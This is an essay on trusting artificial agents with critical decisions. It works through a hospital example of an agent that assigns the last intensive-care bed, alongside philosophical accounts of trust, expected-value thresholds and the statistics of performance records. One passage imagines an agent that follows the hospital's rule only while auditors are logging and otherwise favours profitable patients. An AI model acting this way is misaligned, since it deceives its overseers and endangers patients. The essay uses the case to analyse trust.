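# Trusting artificial agents with critical decisions: belief, emotion and expected performance

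## What it means to trust a decision and the one who makes it

Trust is an attitude that people take towards those they depend on when something could go wrong. A patient who trusts a surgeon, or a tourist who trusts a stranger's directions, stands to lose something if that person proves careless or dishonest. Philosophers, psychologists and management scholars have mainly studied trust between people. Moral philosophers came to the subject late, and in 1986 Annette Baier complained in *Trust and Antitrust* of "a strange silence" about it in her field. The subject has since widened to include artificial agents, which are software systems or robots that choose and carry out actions with little or no human direction at each step. Trust in such an agent matters most when the agent makes a critical decision, one with grave stakes that is hard to check in time or to reverse afterwards.

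Suppose that at three in the morning a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it, a woman with pneumonia and a man with a head injury. The senior doctor on duty, Dr Lind, is operating and cannot leave the theatre for two hours. For nights like this she has handed the choice to an artificial agent, which reads the patients' records and assigns the bed. The hospital's rule is to give the bed to the patient whose chance of survival it raises most. The agent estimates the woman's chance at 80% in intensive care and 40% on the ward, and the man's at 70% and 50%. The bed would add 40 percentage points for her and 20 for him, so the agent gives it to her. No doctor can check the choice before it takes effect, and by the time Dr Lind is free it will be too late to undo.

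Dr Lind has plainly let the agent decide. Whether she trusts it, and whether she ought to, depends on what trust is.

### A trusts B to do X

People who say "I trust her" rarely mean that they would trust her with everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* quotes a formula from the political theorist Russell Hardin: A trusts B to do X. A is the trustor, B is the trustee and X is the task. You might trust a neighbour to water your plants but not to look after your daughter. In Baier's formula, A trusts B with a valued thing, C, which in the bed case would be the two patients' lives.

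Baier's version shows more clearly how much latitude a trustee has. Someone who looks after a thing for you must use some judgement about how to do it, within limits you rarely spell out. Her example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting. The babysitter means well but has still acted in an untrustworthy way, because the parents entrusted her only with the child. An agent that freed a second bed by discharging a third patient would overstep in the same way, even if this saved more lives overall.

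Some philosophers doubt that the three-part relation is the basic one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes Paul Faulkner's argument that an infant trusts its mother without any task in mind, so "A trusts B" must be more basic. He may be right about infants, but Dr Lind has delegated one job, and her confidence in how the agent assigns beds gives her no reason to let it choose antibiotics.

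The formula usually comes with three conditions. The trustor must accept being vulnerable to the trustee, rely on the trustee to be competent at the task, and rely on the trustee to be willing to do it.

Vulnerability comes first because trust would be unnecessary if the outcome were guaranteed. It also explains why close monitoring is in tension with trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the common view that, past some threshold, the more a trustor monitors and constrains the trustee, the less she trusts. Dr Lind would need far less trust if the agent only displayed a recommendation and she had ten minutes to overrule it than she needs at three in the morning from inside an operating theatre. Precautions, however, are compatible with trust. A parent can trust a teenager with the car and still buy extra insurance, and Dr Lind can trust the agent and still keep a ventilator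 ready on the ward for whichever patient does not get the bed.

Competence is the easiest condition of trust to apply to a machine, while willingness is harder. For some theorists, including Hardin, willingness depends only on how likely the trustee is to have and keep a motive to do the task. Others require the right kind of motive, and on their view it is unclear what a program that assigns beds could have that would count as one.

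### Disappointment and betrayal

Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something more. To rely on something happening is to plan on it happening, whatever one thinks of the motives behind it. One can rely on it despite having doubts.

Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by arguing that a person who trusts can be betrayed, while one who merely relies can only be disappointed. If your alarm clock breaks and you oversleep, you feel disappointed, perhaps angry, but the clock has not betrayed you. A friend who promised to wake you and couldn't be bothered has at least let you down.

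People can rely on a person without trusting him, just as they rely on the clock in the encyclopedia's example. Baier's example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, he would have upset their day, but he would not have let them down. Baier also noticed that reliance can outlive trust. After a poisoning scare, customers with nowhere else to shop keep buying the food, but they now count on the security guards and the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. She proposed that trust, unlike mere reliance, means counting on the other person's good will, though later philosophers have disputed this.

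The test has exceptions. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting misuse, hoping that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible. If the car comes back dented, they are more likely to feel disappointed than betrayed, though it seems natural to say that they trusted the teenager. Still, the test works well enough to show the difficulty with machines. If a junior doctor had assigned the bed and given it to a friend's father, Dr Lind could fairly say that the doctor had betrayed her. If the agent had instead misread a decimal point, she might have a serious complaint against the firm that sold it or the managers who bought it, but it would be odd to say that the software had betrayed her.

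Many philosophers conclude that nobody can really trust an artificial agent and that "trust in AI" is only reliance. Karen Jones left the possibility open in 1996, when she wrote that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial", that have something like a will. Faulkner distinguishes predictive trust, which is reliance together with a belief that the trustee will do what is expected. He counts this as real trust, although nobody can betray it. Dr Lind could trust the agent in this sense without settling whether it has a will. Ordinary speakers seem comfortable talking about trust in AI. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a preprint in which participants found "I trust the AI" a natural thing to say and "I trust the moon" an unnatural one.

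### From deserving trust to acting on it

Much confusion about trusting machines comes from using the word "trust" for four different things. Everett and colleagues, a group of psychologists and ethicists, distinguish them in their review of the research.

Trustworthiness is the trustee's property of deserving trust. For the agent, it depends on facts such as how often its survival estimates are wrong and how it handles a patient unlike any in its training data. Perceived trustworthiness is Dr Lind's judgement of those facts, which she may have formed from a sales demonstration and an uneventful first month. Trust is her attitude, a willingness to rely on the agent when she cannot be sure of the result. Her trusting behaviour is switching the agent on and going into theatre.

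Any of these can occur without the next. The agent may deserve trust without appearing to. Dr Lind may switch it on without trusting it at all, because the hospital has given her no colleague to ask, so counting how often staff use the agent would not show how much they trust it. She may also trust it more than it deserves, which is called overtrust. Even good evidence would not fully protect her from this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, for which the trustor has good reasons, from well-grounded trust, where the trustee really is trustworthy. If the vendor had faked the test results convincingly enough, Dr Lind's trust would be justified but not well-grounded.

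Psychologists mostly borrow their account of how the four connect from a paper about offices. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trustor expects the other party to do something that matters to her, and is willing whether or not she can monitor or control them. The trustor's perception of the trustee rests on three bases:

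- Ability is the set of skills that the trustee has in the domain in question. A brilliant analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer.
- Benevolence is the trustee's wish to do good to the trustor, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is the trustee's adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. Consistency alone does not suffice, since a trustee may be consistently selfish.

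The model also includes the trustor's propensity to trust, a stable trait that differs from person to person and largely determines her trust before she knows anything about the trustee. This propensity and her view of the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity together determine how much she trusts. She then weighs her trust against the risk she perceives in the situation, and acts only if the trust is greater. The outcome affects how she views the trustee next time. Weighing trust against risk explains why Dr Lind might let the agent schedule routine scans but balk at letting it allocate the last bed, even if she trusts it equally in both cases, because the stakes are different.

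Mayer and colleagues illustrate the three bases with the example of a mentor. A mentor with great ability and known integrity may still have no attachment to the younger employee, who would then be unwise to confess mistakes to him. A kind mentor who doesn't know the company can ruin the employee's career by telling the wrong person about those mistakes. They also argue that predictability is not the same as trust. Employees don't bring bad news to a boss who always punishes the bearer, because they can predict what he will do.

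The model was made for offices, and two of its features matter when researchers apply it to machines. First, it covers only a trustee whom the trustor perceives as acting with volition. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, but he does not trust the rain. The model therefore covers Dr Lind only if she perceives the agent as acting with volition, whether or not it does. Second, the model includes benevolence, which is hard to apply to machines. Researchers who adapted the model to automation replaced ability, benevolence and integrity with performance, purpose and process. Everett and colleagues observe that in one questionnaire built on the adaptation, the items on purpose concern whether developers designed the system for a particular task. A system can meet that standard even if its designers had a bad purpose. Integrity is somewhat easier to apply, at least to outward behaviour,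 because staff can check whether the agent follows the hospital's rule every night.

### Outcome, procedure and decider

All of this concerns trust in a trustee, but people also speak of trusting a decision. When Dr Lind calls the agent's choice "a trustworthy decision", she could mean the outcome, the procedure that led to it, or the decider that carried out the procedure.

Luck can give a sound procedure a bad outcome or a worthless procedure a good one. Suppose the agent's estimates are correct and one patient's survival does not affect the other's. The woman, in intensive care, has a 20% chance of dying, and the man, on the ward, has a 50% chance. Both therefore die on 10% of such nights, even though the agent applied a sound rule to correct estimates and had no better choice. Now suppose that a fault makes the agent give the bed to whichever patient's record it opens first. This procedure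 is worthless, yet if either record is equally likely to come first, both patients survive on 34% of such nights, compared with 40% under the hospital's rule. A doctor who finds both patients alive in the morning therefore learns very little about how the agent chose between them.

People often judge a decision partly by its outcome, even when they know what the decider knew. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave twenty students short descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each, from 3 for clearly correct to −3 for inexcusable. In one description, a physician goes ahead with a heart bypass that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life, but that kills 8% of patients. The students knew these odds, as the physician did. They gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across 140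 pairs of cases that differed only in outcome, they rated the decision higher after a success in 44% and after a failure in 9%, and equally in the rest. In the same series of studies, good outcomes also raised participants' ratings of the decider's competence and their willingness to let that person decide for them. When the researchers asked some participants whether outcomes should count, they said no. The sample of twenty was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 online participants, reports the same effect.

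Outcomes are sometimes relevant. Baron and Hershey grant that someone who knows less than the decider did can fairly treat a disaster as a sign that the decider had reason to expect one. Dr Lind is partly in that position in the morning, unless the agent has kept a record of its estimates that she can review.

Trusting the decider also differs from trusting the procedure. A trustworthy doctor may follow a poor procedure, for example by skipping a step at the end of a twenty-hour shift. Conversely, an agent might apply the hospital's rule whenever auditors are logging its choices and otherwise favour the patient whose treatment earns the hospital more. If the auditors happen to be logging tonight, the agent's procedure will be faultless, but Dr Lind would still be wrong to trust the agent. The distinction would hardly arise with a printed scoring chart, which contains only one procedure, whereas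 an artificial agent selects its own steps and may select different ones tomorrow. Dr Lind must hand over the bed before there is any outcome, and she cannot watch the procedure from the theatre, so she has to trust the decider.

### What the trust might rest on

Her trust could have several grounds. She may believe that the agent will assign the bed well. She may rely on its record on earlier nights, or on its stated confidence, leaving the choice to it only when that confidence is high. She may have faith in it and commit herself beyond what her evidence supports. Her trust may be an emotion, a feeling of optimism or security about the agent that does not reduce to any belief. Or she may hold that the agent, or the people who answer for it, ought to get the choice right, whatever she predicts they will do.

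## Trust as belief that the agent will perform

Dr Lind may believe that the agent will give the bed to the right patient. Some theorists hold that trust is just a belief like this, or an estimate of how likely it is to be true. On their view, a trustee's feelings and character matter only so far as they help predict what the trustee will do. That makes the view easy to apply to machines, and it lets a trustor calculate how reliable a trustee has to be.

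### Trust as a probability

The sociologist Diego Gambetta gave the best-known definition of this kind in his 1988 essay *Can We Trust Trust?* He defined trust as a particular level of subjective probability, the trustor's own estimate of how likely another agent is to perform some action. She makes the estimate before she can monitor the action, or without ever being able to, and the action has to affect what she does herself. Dr Lind's position in theatre fits this definition.

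Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, sets out this view using a scale on which 1 is complete trust, 0 is complete distrust and 0.5 is uncertainty. Each trustor makes their own estimate, so two doctors with different evidence could reasonably rate the same agent at 0.9 and 0.7.

At some point, the estimated probability is high enough to act on. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, quote Gambetta as saying that calling someone trustworthy implies that the probability is "high enough for us to consider engaging in some form of cooperation with him". He does not say in that passage how high it must be.

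James Coleman, another sociologist, answered the question in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990) by treating trust as a bet. Let p be the probability that the trustee comes through, G what the trustor gains if so, and L what she loses if not. She measures both against what she would have if she did not trust at all. Her expected gain is pG and her expected loss is (1 − p)L, so she should trust when

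pG > (1 − p)L.

The right-hand side equals L − pL. Adding pL to both sides gives p(L + G) > L, and therefore

p > L / (L + G).

Suppose Dr Lind could have the bed held empty until she leaves theatre at five, and would then choose correctly herself. The correct choice is the patient whom the bed would help more, whether or not that patient lives. If the agent chooses correctly at three, that patient gets intensive care two hours sooner, which Dr Lind values at 1. If it chooses wrongly, the wrong patient gets the bed and she cannot undo it, which she counts as a loss of 20. She should therefore switch the agent on only if its chance of choosing correctly is above 20/21, or about 95%. At 90%, the expected value of switching it on is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so she should hold the bed. At 97%, the expected value is 0.97 − 0.6 = 0.37, so she should switch the agent on.

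The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. If the agent were scheduling routine scans, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 1, the threshold would be 50%.

Castelfranchi and Falcone think many sensible people would not follow such a rule in every case. In their own model, a trustor also has a limit on acceptable harm and refuses if the possible harm exceeds it, however unlikely that harm is and however large the gain. For this reason, Dr Lind might refuse to let any software switch off a ventilator, even at odds she would accept for the bed.

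### When the alternative can also fail

Coleman's threshold assumes that the trustor has something safe to fall back on. Often she has not. Suppose both patients are getting worse and nobody can hold the bed until five. The only alternative to the agent is a junior doctor, who would choose correctly with probability q. If the gain and loss are the same whoever chooses, Dr Lind should prefer the agent when

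pG − (1 − p)L > qG − (1 − q)L.

This rearranges to p(L + G) − L > q(L + G) − L. Adding L to both sides and dividing by L + G gives p > q, which compares only the success rates and no longer involves the 95% threshold.

Say the agent would be right 90% of the time and the junior doctor 85%. Compared with holding the bed empty, using the agent is worth −1.1 and using the doctor −2.15. Both fall short of the threshold, so Dr Lind would do better to hold the bed if she could. Since she can't, she should use the agent. Someone who insists that a machine must be right 95% of the time before it decides anything about a life is comparing it, perhaps without noticing, with an alternative that never fails.

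The result depends on the stakes being equal, and they may not be. Suppose nurses feel able to question a junior doctor and catch half of her mistakes in time, but do not question the agent. The average loss from her mistakes then falls from 20 to 10, and her expected value rises to 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65. This is higher than the agent's −1.1, although she is still wrong more often. A fair comparison therefore has to consider both how often each decider makes mistakes and what happens afterwards.

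### Hardin and the trustee's interests

Neither Gambetta's definition nor Coleman's rule explains why a trustee would perform. Russell Hardin, the political theorist whose formula for trust is "A trusts B to do X", kept the idea that trust is an estimate but added an account of the trustee's reasons. In a passage quoted in *Trust: A Philosophical Study* (Simpson, 2023), Hardin wrote that "I believe you are trustworthy" and "I trust you" are equivalent. The trustor roughly estimates whether the trustee will be trustworthy and corrects the estimate as evidence comes in.

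Dr Lind estimates whether the trustee's interests, in Hardin's phrase, encapsulate her own. A trustworthy person wants the relationship to continue, and so treats the trustor's interests as part of his own. A plumber who hopes you will hire him again has a reason to care whether your pipes leak. An artificial agent that assigns beds probably has no stake in keeping Dr Lind as a client, but the firm that supplies it does, so on Hardin's account she would look to the firm.

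In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carolyn McLeod objects to Hardin's account with the case of a sexist employer. He treats the women who work for him reasonably well so that they will stay, and he wants them to stay because he daydreams about having sex with them. The women have an interest in not being objectified, but as long as they never find out, he can ignore that interest and keep them by looking after enough of their other interests. Hardin's account implies that he is trustworthy, but the women would disagree if they knew why they had their jobs. McLeod concludes that Hardin has described reliability rather than trustworthiness.

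A defender of Hardin could reply that the employer fails the test, because he leaves out an interest that matters greatly to the women. But wanting to keep a relationship going gives someone a reason to serve only those interests whose neglect might end it. A hospital's supplier could likewise keep its agent accurate to keep the contract while quietly selling patients' records, something the hospital never checks for. Dr Lind could rely on the agent's bed assignments, but it would be strange to call the firm trustworthy.

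The employer's motive would matter even to someone who cared only about prediction, because his good treatment of the women lasts only as long as his daydreams do. A trustor who knows why a trustee has behaved well so far can better predict when the good behaviour will stop.

### Trust as a belief

Philosophers call an account of trust doxastic if it identifies trust with a belief about the trustee. Pamela Hieronymi defended such an account in *The Reasons of Trust* (2008), arguing that trust in the full sense always involves a belief that the trustee is trustworthy.

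A doxastic account of trust is stricter than a probabilistic one because it requires outright belief that the agent will perform. Simpson points out that a theory can treat trust as an assessment that may be true or false without requiring such belief. The economist Partha Dasgupta, for example, requires only correct expectations. Dr Lind might give the agent a 60% chance of choosing well and expect it, on balance, to do so, yet hesitate to say she believed it would.

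The two views differ most clearly when the possible gain is large and the possible loss small. Suppose Dr Lind's assistant could ring a retired specialist at three in the morning. He almost never answers, but his advice would be worth 20 and a wasted call would lose only 1. Coleman's threshold is then 1/21, or about 5%, so even a one-in-ten chance of an answer justifies the call. By Coleman's rule, she should place her trust in the specialist. Hieronymi's account implies that she doesn't trust him to answer, since she believes he won't. It seems better to describe the call as a gamble with little to lose.

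The doxastic account also explains why nobody can trust someone they believe is untrustworthy. Suppose Dr Lind believes that the agent will give the bed to the wrong patient. She may still switch it on if every alternative is worse, and she may hope that she is mistaken. But it would be very odd for her to say "I trust it to choose correctly, and I believe it will choose wrongly". If trust is a belief that the agent will choose correctly, this is odd because she would be knowingly believing a contradiction. McLeod, who takes this argument from the philosopher Arnon Keren, remarks that most people agree that such trust is impossible and would want any theory of trust to explain why.

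We also can't believe something just by deciding to, and the same seems to be true of trust. Baier noticed that most of us can't trust someone just because they say "Trust me!" We either trust them already or want to know why we should. If the hospital's managers offered Dr Lind a bonus for trusting the agent, she could switch it on to earn the bonus, but the money would not make her think better of the agent's judgement.

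Hieronymi also concludes that the benefits of trusting someone cannot be reasons for trust in the full sense, because they have no bearing on whether that person is trustworthy. A manager who tells Dr Lind that trusting the agent would spare her a great deal of worry may well be right, but he has only given her a reason to wish that she trusted it. Evidence about how well the agent chooses would be a reason to trust it.

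### Carrying the belief model over to machines

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, artificial intelligence researchers at a psychology institute in Rome, wanted a model of trust that software agents could use. They thought a bare probability left out what a trustor most needs to know. They imagine an anxious father whose daughter is going home with a boy from her brother's school. The father asks his son about the boy's character and upbringing, rather than the probability that the boy will assault her. He has no interest in the boy's artistic talent or the colour of his car. He couldn't tell from a probability alone which of these facts should change it.

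Castelfranchi and Falcone therefore build the estimate from beliefs. The trustor has a goal and believes she needs the trustee in order to reach it, or at least that she will do better with the trustee than without. She also believes that the trustee is competent and will do what she needs. If the trustee has a mind, she believes that it intends to do the task, that it won't change its mind, and that it knows it can do it. Castelfranchi and Falcone allow that a trustee may lack a mind, though their paper deals only with trustees that have one. For a program without intentions, believing that it is willing means only believing that it will do the task.

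They calculate a degree of trust from these beliefs by multiplying three quantities, each between 0 and 1: how sure the trustor is that the trustee will have the opportunity to act, that it has the ability, and that it will act. Suppose Dr Lind is 98% sure that the records system will stay up tonight, 96% sure that the agent can compare two such patients correctly, and 98% sure that it will apply the hospital's rule rather than stall or do something else. Each figure is above her 95% threshold, but their product is about 92%. Three equal figures would each have to be more than 98% to reach the threshold.

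The paper states that the multiplication treats the three as independent. If a network fault would both cut off the records and spoil the agent's comparisons, the same bad nights count twice and the product is too low. The paper's quantities also measure how much the trustor trusts her own beliefs, so the result is not strictly a probability. The breakdown is mainly useful in practice because it shows where the doubt comes from. Two agents might both come out at 92%, one because the hospital's network is poor and the other because its survival estimates are. Dr Lind would call an engineer about the network, but fixing it would not improve the estimates. She might also reasonably make different decisions about the two agents, since a trustor can have complete confidence in a trustee and still doubt that anyone could succeed in the conditions.

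The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo went further and took the mind out of the trustor as well. *Modelling Trust in Artificial Agents* (2010) is about e-trust, meaning trust in digital settings, and in particular trust between the artificial agents of one system. Suppose the agent that assigns beds needs a reading of the man's brain scan. Taddeo's model would work roughly as follows:

1. The trustor has a goal that it can pursue alone or through another agent. The bed agent could analyse the scan itself or ask a scanning agent.
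2. It measures the other agent's trustworthiness as the share of its past actions towards similar goals that succeeded. If the scanning agent has returned 188 correct readings out of 200, the figure is 94%.
3. It compares this figure with a threshold, say 90%.
4. If the figure is higher, it delegates the task and saves itself the effort of doing the work or supervising it.
5. It adds the result to the record. One wrong reading would lower the figure to 188 out of 201, or about 93.5%.

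For Taddeo, e-trust is a second-order property, meaning a property of a relation. Here, the relation is the bed agent asking the scanning agent for a reading. When the bed agent asks because it considers the scanning agent trustworthy, the asking gains the property of being advantageous to the bed agent, and that property is e-trust.

None of this requires feelings, or even beliefs in the ordinary sense, since the agent only needs to store a fraction and compare it with a threshold. Whether that fraction is a good guide to the next case depends on the records of past performance. The model also shows a risk to the person at the end of the chain. If a wrong reading always leads to a wrong assignment, a bed agent that relies on readings that are right 94% of the time can be right at most 94% of the time, however well it does everything else. Dr Lind required 95%, but the bed agent used a threshold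 of 90%, which was set without considering what she stood to lose.

Chen returns to cases where a person trusts an artificial agent. He describes trust as a relation between four things: the trustor, the trustee, an action and the goal that makes the action desirable. The goal matters because one action can serve several goals. Dr Lind wants the bed assigned to raise survival as much as possible, while a finance manager may want it assigned to shorten stays. If both watched the same agent make the same choice, one could be right to trust it and the other wrong. "A trusts B to do X" does not distinguish the two cases unless X includes the goal.

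Kearns (2022), in *Contextual Trust*, a Stanford undergraduate thesis, also argues for a fourth part but makes it the context. Kearns used to lend his car to an English friend who had just passed a driving test in the suburbs, until the friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. Kearns still trusts him to drive alone near the university, but not in the city. Kearns anticipates the objection that one could instead treat driving in the suburbs and driving in the city as two different actions. Either way, p has to be the agent's chance of success in the circumstances at hand. An agent that is right about 97% of adults may do much worse with a child who has a rare heart defect, so if that child is Dr Lind's patient, she needs the figure for the child.

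### Trust, belief and mere reliance

Karen Jones calls accounts like Gambetta's and Hardin's "risk-assessment views" and criticises them for failing to separate trust from mere reliance. Chen puts the objection in terms of his own model, saying that an artificial agent may pass any probability threshold and people may still only rely on it, because its failure would disappoint them but not betray them. Mark Ryan had already used this point in 2020 against talk of "trustworthy AI".

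The economist Oliver Williamson distinguished trust from calculation and concluded that commerce could do without trust. He argued that if "trust" only means judging a risk worth taking, the word adds nothing, and economists should keep it for family, friends and lovers. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that he would be right if trust were only a subjective probability. They reply that risk concerns an outcome, while trust consists of beliefs about a person's abilities and motives, and the probability follows from those beliefs.

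That reply explains why trust is richer than a number, but it doesn't fully answer Jones. A burglar may plan a break-in around a detailed theory of a night watchman's habits and motives without trusting him. Hardin does better because he specifies what the belief must be about. As Simpson notes, you may firmly predict that your worst enemy will expose your flaws, and a defender of the belief account can say that this is not trust because you don't believe he is trustworthy.

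Chen replies that "mere reliance" describes people's relationship with artificial agents less plausibly than it did in the 1990s, because people now build so much of their lives around these agents and are so exposed when they fail. He concedes that vulnerability alone does not amount to trust, since people are vulnerable to tornadoes and do not resent them. He adds that artificial agents, unlike the weather, have states directed at things in the world, which they derive from the intentions of the people who build and use them. This strengthens his case, but few people feel betrayed by a thermostat, which also gets its purpose from its makers.

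Jones's objection therefore seems right about what trust is, at least against Gambetta. But if the agent chooses correctly more often than the junior doctor and its mistakes are no worse, the patients are better off with the agent, whether or not Dr Lind's attitude counts as trust.

Richard Holton objects to the belief account because he thinks people can trust without believing. He suggests that you might trust a friend to be sincere without believing that she will be. McLeod adds that someone who already believed it would arguably have no need to trust. Holton also describes a drama class game in which you close your eyes and fall backwards for the others to catch you. You have no settled belief that they will, and it feels as if you are deciding whether to trust them. People can't decide to believe things in this way, so if they can decide to trust, trust is not a belief.

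The claim that belief makes trust unnecessary is the weakest part of this case, because belief is not certainty. Dr Lind can believe that the agent will choose correctly while knowing that it gets three cases in a hundred wrong. The decision to fall is a stronger objection. Hieronymi answers that trust without the belief is not trust in the full sense, and that the person being trusted may legitimately complain. If you told your friend that you had no view on whether she was sincere but had decided to trust her, she would probably feel that you didn't trust her very much.

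Simpson doubts that either side can win, because people use the word "trust" for several different attitudes. He pairs Holton's cases with one that favours the belief view. A group of oligarchs who dislike one another agree to raise prices in stages. The first to raise her prices has to trust the others to follow and not undercut her, and she does so only because she has good reason to believe they will follow, not out of affection or optimism.

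Even if Holton is right about people, his examples offer little support for trusting a machine without believing that it will perform. Trusting a friend shows her respect, and a shopkeeper who puts a convicted thief on the till gives him a way back into honest society. The people who stand behind you in the drama class can see that you are counting on them. Dr Lind's agent gains nothing from her respect, and her decision to trust it will not improve its estimates. Chen suggests that engineers might change this for agents that learn from rewards, by designing the reward so that an agent responds to being trusted, but Dr Lind would still need evidence that the design had worked.

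You can also hold the belief without trusting. For example, you may believe that a surgeon in another country is entirely trustworthy but not trust her with anything, because you need nothing from her. Castelfranchi and Falcone can account for this, since their trustor must also have a goal and believe that she depends on the trustee. Keren also adds to the belief a response to reasons against taking precautions.

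Jones describes more stubborn cases, in which a person believes that someone is trustworthy but still distrusts them. Dr Lind might read the audits, accept that the agent is right 97% of the time, and still be unable to leave the ward while it chooses. A defender of the belief account could reply that she doesn't really believe the audits. That will sometimes be true, but it need not be. Many nervous passengers would bet a month's salary that their plane will land safely. If Dr Lind is like them, another audit will not help her, because she already believes that the agent is reliable.

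## What a record of past performance can show

Dr Lind's audits may not change how she feels, but they could still be good evidence. They show how the agent chose on earlier nights. She can use them to judge how it will choose tonight only if the record is long enough and tonight resembles the nights it covers.

### How many clean nights are enough

Suppose a panel of doctors reviews the agent's first 300 bed assignments, one a night, and finds no mistakes. This record would not show that the agent never makes mistakes, because an agent that gets one case in a thousand wrong still has about a 74% chance of getting 300 right in a row.

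It is more useful to ask how high the failure rate could be before such a run became surprising. Let p be the agent's chance of getting any one case wrong. Its chance of getting n cases right in a row is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often call a result surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening, so the p to look for is the one at which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

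p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure. Dr Lind's 300 nights without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the panel would need about 30,000 decisions without a failure, which would take about 82 years at one a night.

She needs a longer record for graver decisions, which are often the ones that come up least. By Coleman's rule, she should use the agent only if its failure rate is below G/(L + G), where G is her gain from a correct choice and L her loss from a wrong one. Setting the upper bound, 3/n, equal to that threshold gives n = 3(1 + L/G). For the bed, where the loss is 20 times the gain, 63 clean nights are enough. If the loss were 10,000 times the gain, she would need about 30,000.

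With one failure in n trials, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the agent would need about 475 decisions rather than 300 to bring it down to 1%. The length of the record matters as much as the success rate. An agent with 47 correct choices out of 50 and an agent with 940 out of 1,000 have both succeeded 94% of the time, but luck could have affected the shorter record far more. Taddeo's software agents would treat the two alike because they only compare a stored fraction with a threshold.

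The bound means that an agent with a 1% failure rate would produce a record this clean only about one time in twenty. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the agent's failure rate is below 1%, because that chance also depends on what Dr Lind had reason to think beforehand. If the hospital tries out twenty agents with a 1% failure rate, it should expect about one of them to finish 300 nights without a mistake, and it will probably buy that one.

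### When tonight is different

The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent, that the system stays the same, and that the next case is of the same kind as the earlier ones. In a working hospital, any of these assumptions can fail.

Suppose the 300 assignments date from a flu epidemic and fall into sixty groups of five nearly identical cases. An agent that handles one case in a group correctly will handle the other four correctly too. The panel has seen only about sixty separate tests, so the bound is 5% rather than 1%. Pooling records from many hospitals has the same problem. A hundred hospitals could collect 30,000 decisions in ten months, but if they all use the same software, a fault that appears only when the clocks change would affect all of them on the same night.

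Software also changes more often than doctors do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on what was then the company's leading model, is dated 3 September. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on an update to two related models, followed on 7 October, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. By 17 November the company had a successor to Astra, described in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). A hospital that had put GPT-6 Astra in charge of beds on its first day could have recorded at most 75 nightly decisions before the successor appeared. If all 75 had been correct, the bound would have been 4%, low enough for Dr Lind's bed but far above 1 in 10,000.

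The hospital does not have to discard the old record after every update. It could keep using the old version for as long as the supplier allows, or run the new version on the 300 old cases and compare the two versions' choices. Rerunning the cases would be a good test of an agent that chooses from written records, if nobody used those cases to train the new version. But it would only show that the new version handles the old cases well.

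The agent can also become less reliable without any change to its software. Chen notes that engineers define reliability as the probability that an item performs a required function under given conditions for a stated time. Suppose the hospital group moves the agent from a city hospital to a rural one, where the ward has fewer nurses and no specialist at night. Patients on that ward do worse than the agent predicts, so it misjudges how much each would gain from intensive care. Its record in the city remains accurate, but it describes how the agent performed when the alternative to intensive care was a better-staffed ward.

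Performance in rare emergencies is harder still to assess, because even a long record contains few of them. If an emergency such as a train crash happens one night in a hundred, 300 nights will include about three. An agent that fails in 63% of emergencies has a 5% chance of getting all three right. So the same record that limits the overall failure rate to 1% is compatible with an agent that gets most emergencies wrong. Dr Lind could reasonably let an agent with this record assign beds on an ordinary night and still insist that someone call her out of theatre for a train crash.

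### Reliability without an explanation

A count of successes doesn't explain why the agent succeeds, so Dr Lind can't easily use it to tell which changes matter. She might want to know how the agent works, but according to a view called computational reliabilism, she can be justified in believing its output without knowing this, as long as a reliable process produced it. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

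Durán and Formanek developed the view for computer simulations in 2018, and Durán and Jongsma applied it to medical AI in 2021. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) describe the evidence a reliabilist would look for. Some of it concerns technical performance, including how the developers collected their data and whether they checked the system in ways that suited its purpose. Some concerns the science built into the system, such as whether the agent's survival estimates draw on sound medical research. The rest comes from other researchers and regulators, who test the results and debate their limits.

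Durán and Pozzi use BenevolentAI, a machine-learning system for finding drugs, to illustrate the role of debate. The system identified baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in certain patients. The team using the system agreed and became more cautious about recommending the drug for those patients, without anyone having to look inside the system.

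Evidence of this kind can support trust in settings that a record of successes doesn't cover. If the developers tested the agent on rural wards as well as city ones, Dr Lind has some reason to trust it on a rural ward before it has been used there. But computational reliabilism requires less reliability than Dr Lind does. Durán and Pozzi define a reliable algorithm as one that consistently gives outputs of scientific value more often than not, so an agent that was right 60% of the time might pass, while Dr Lind's threshold for the bed is 95%.

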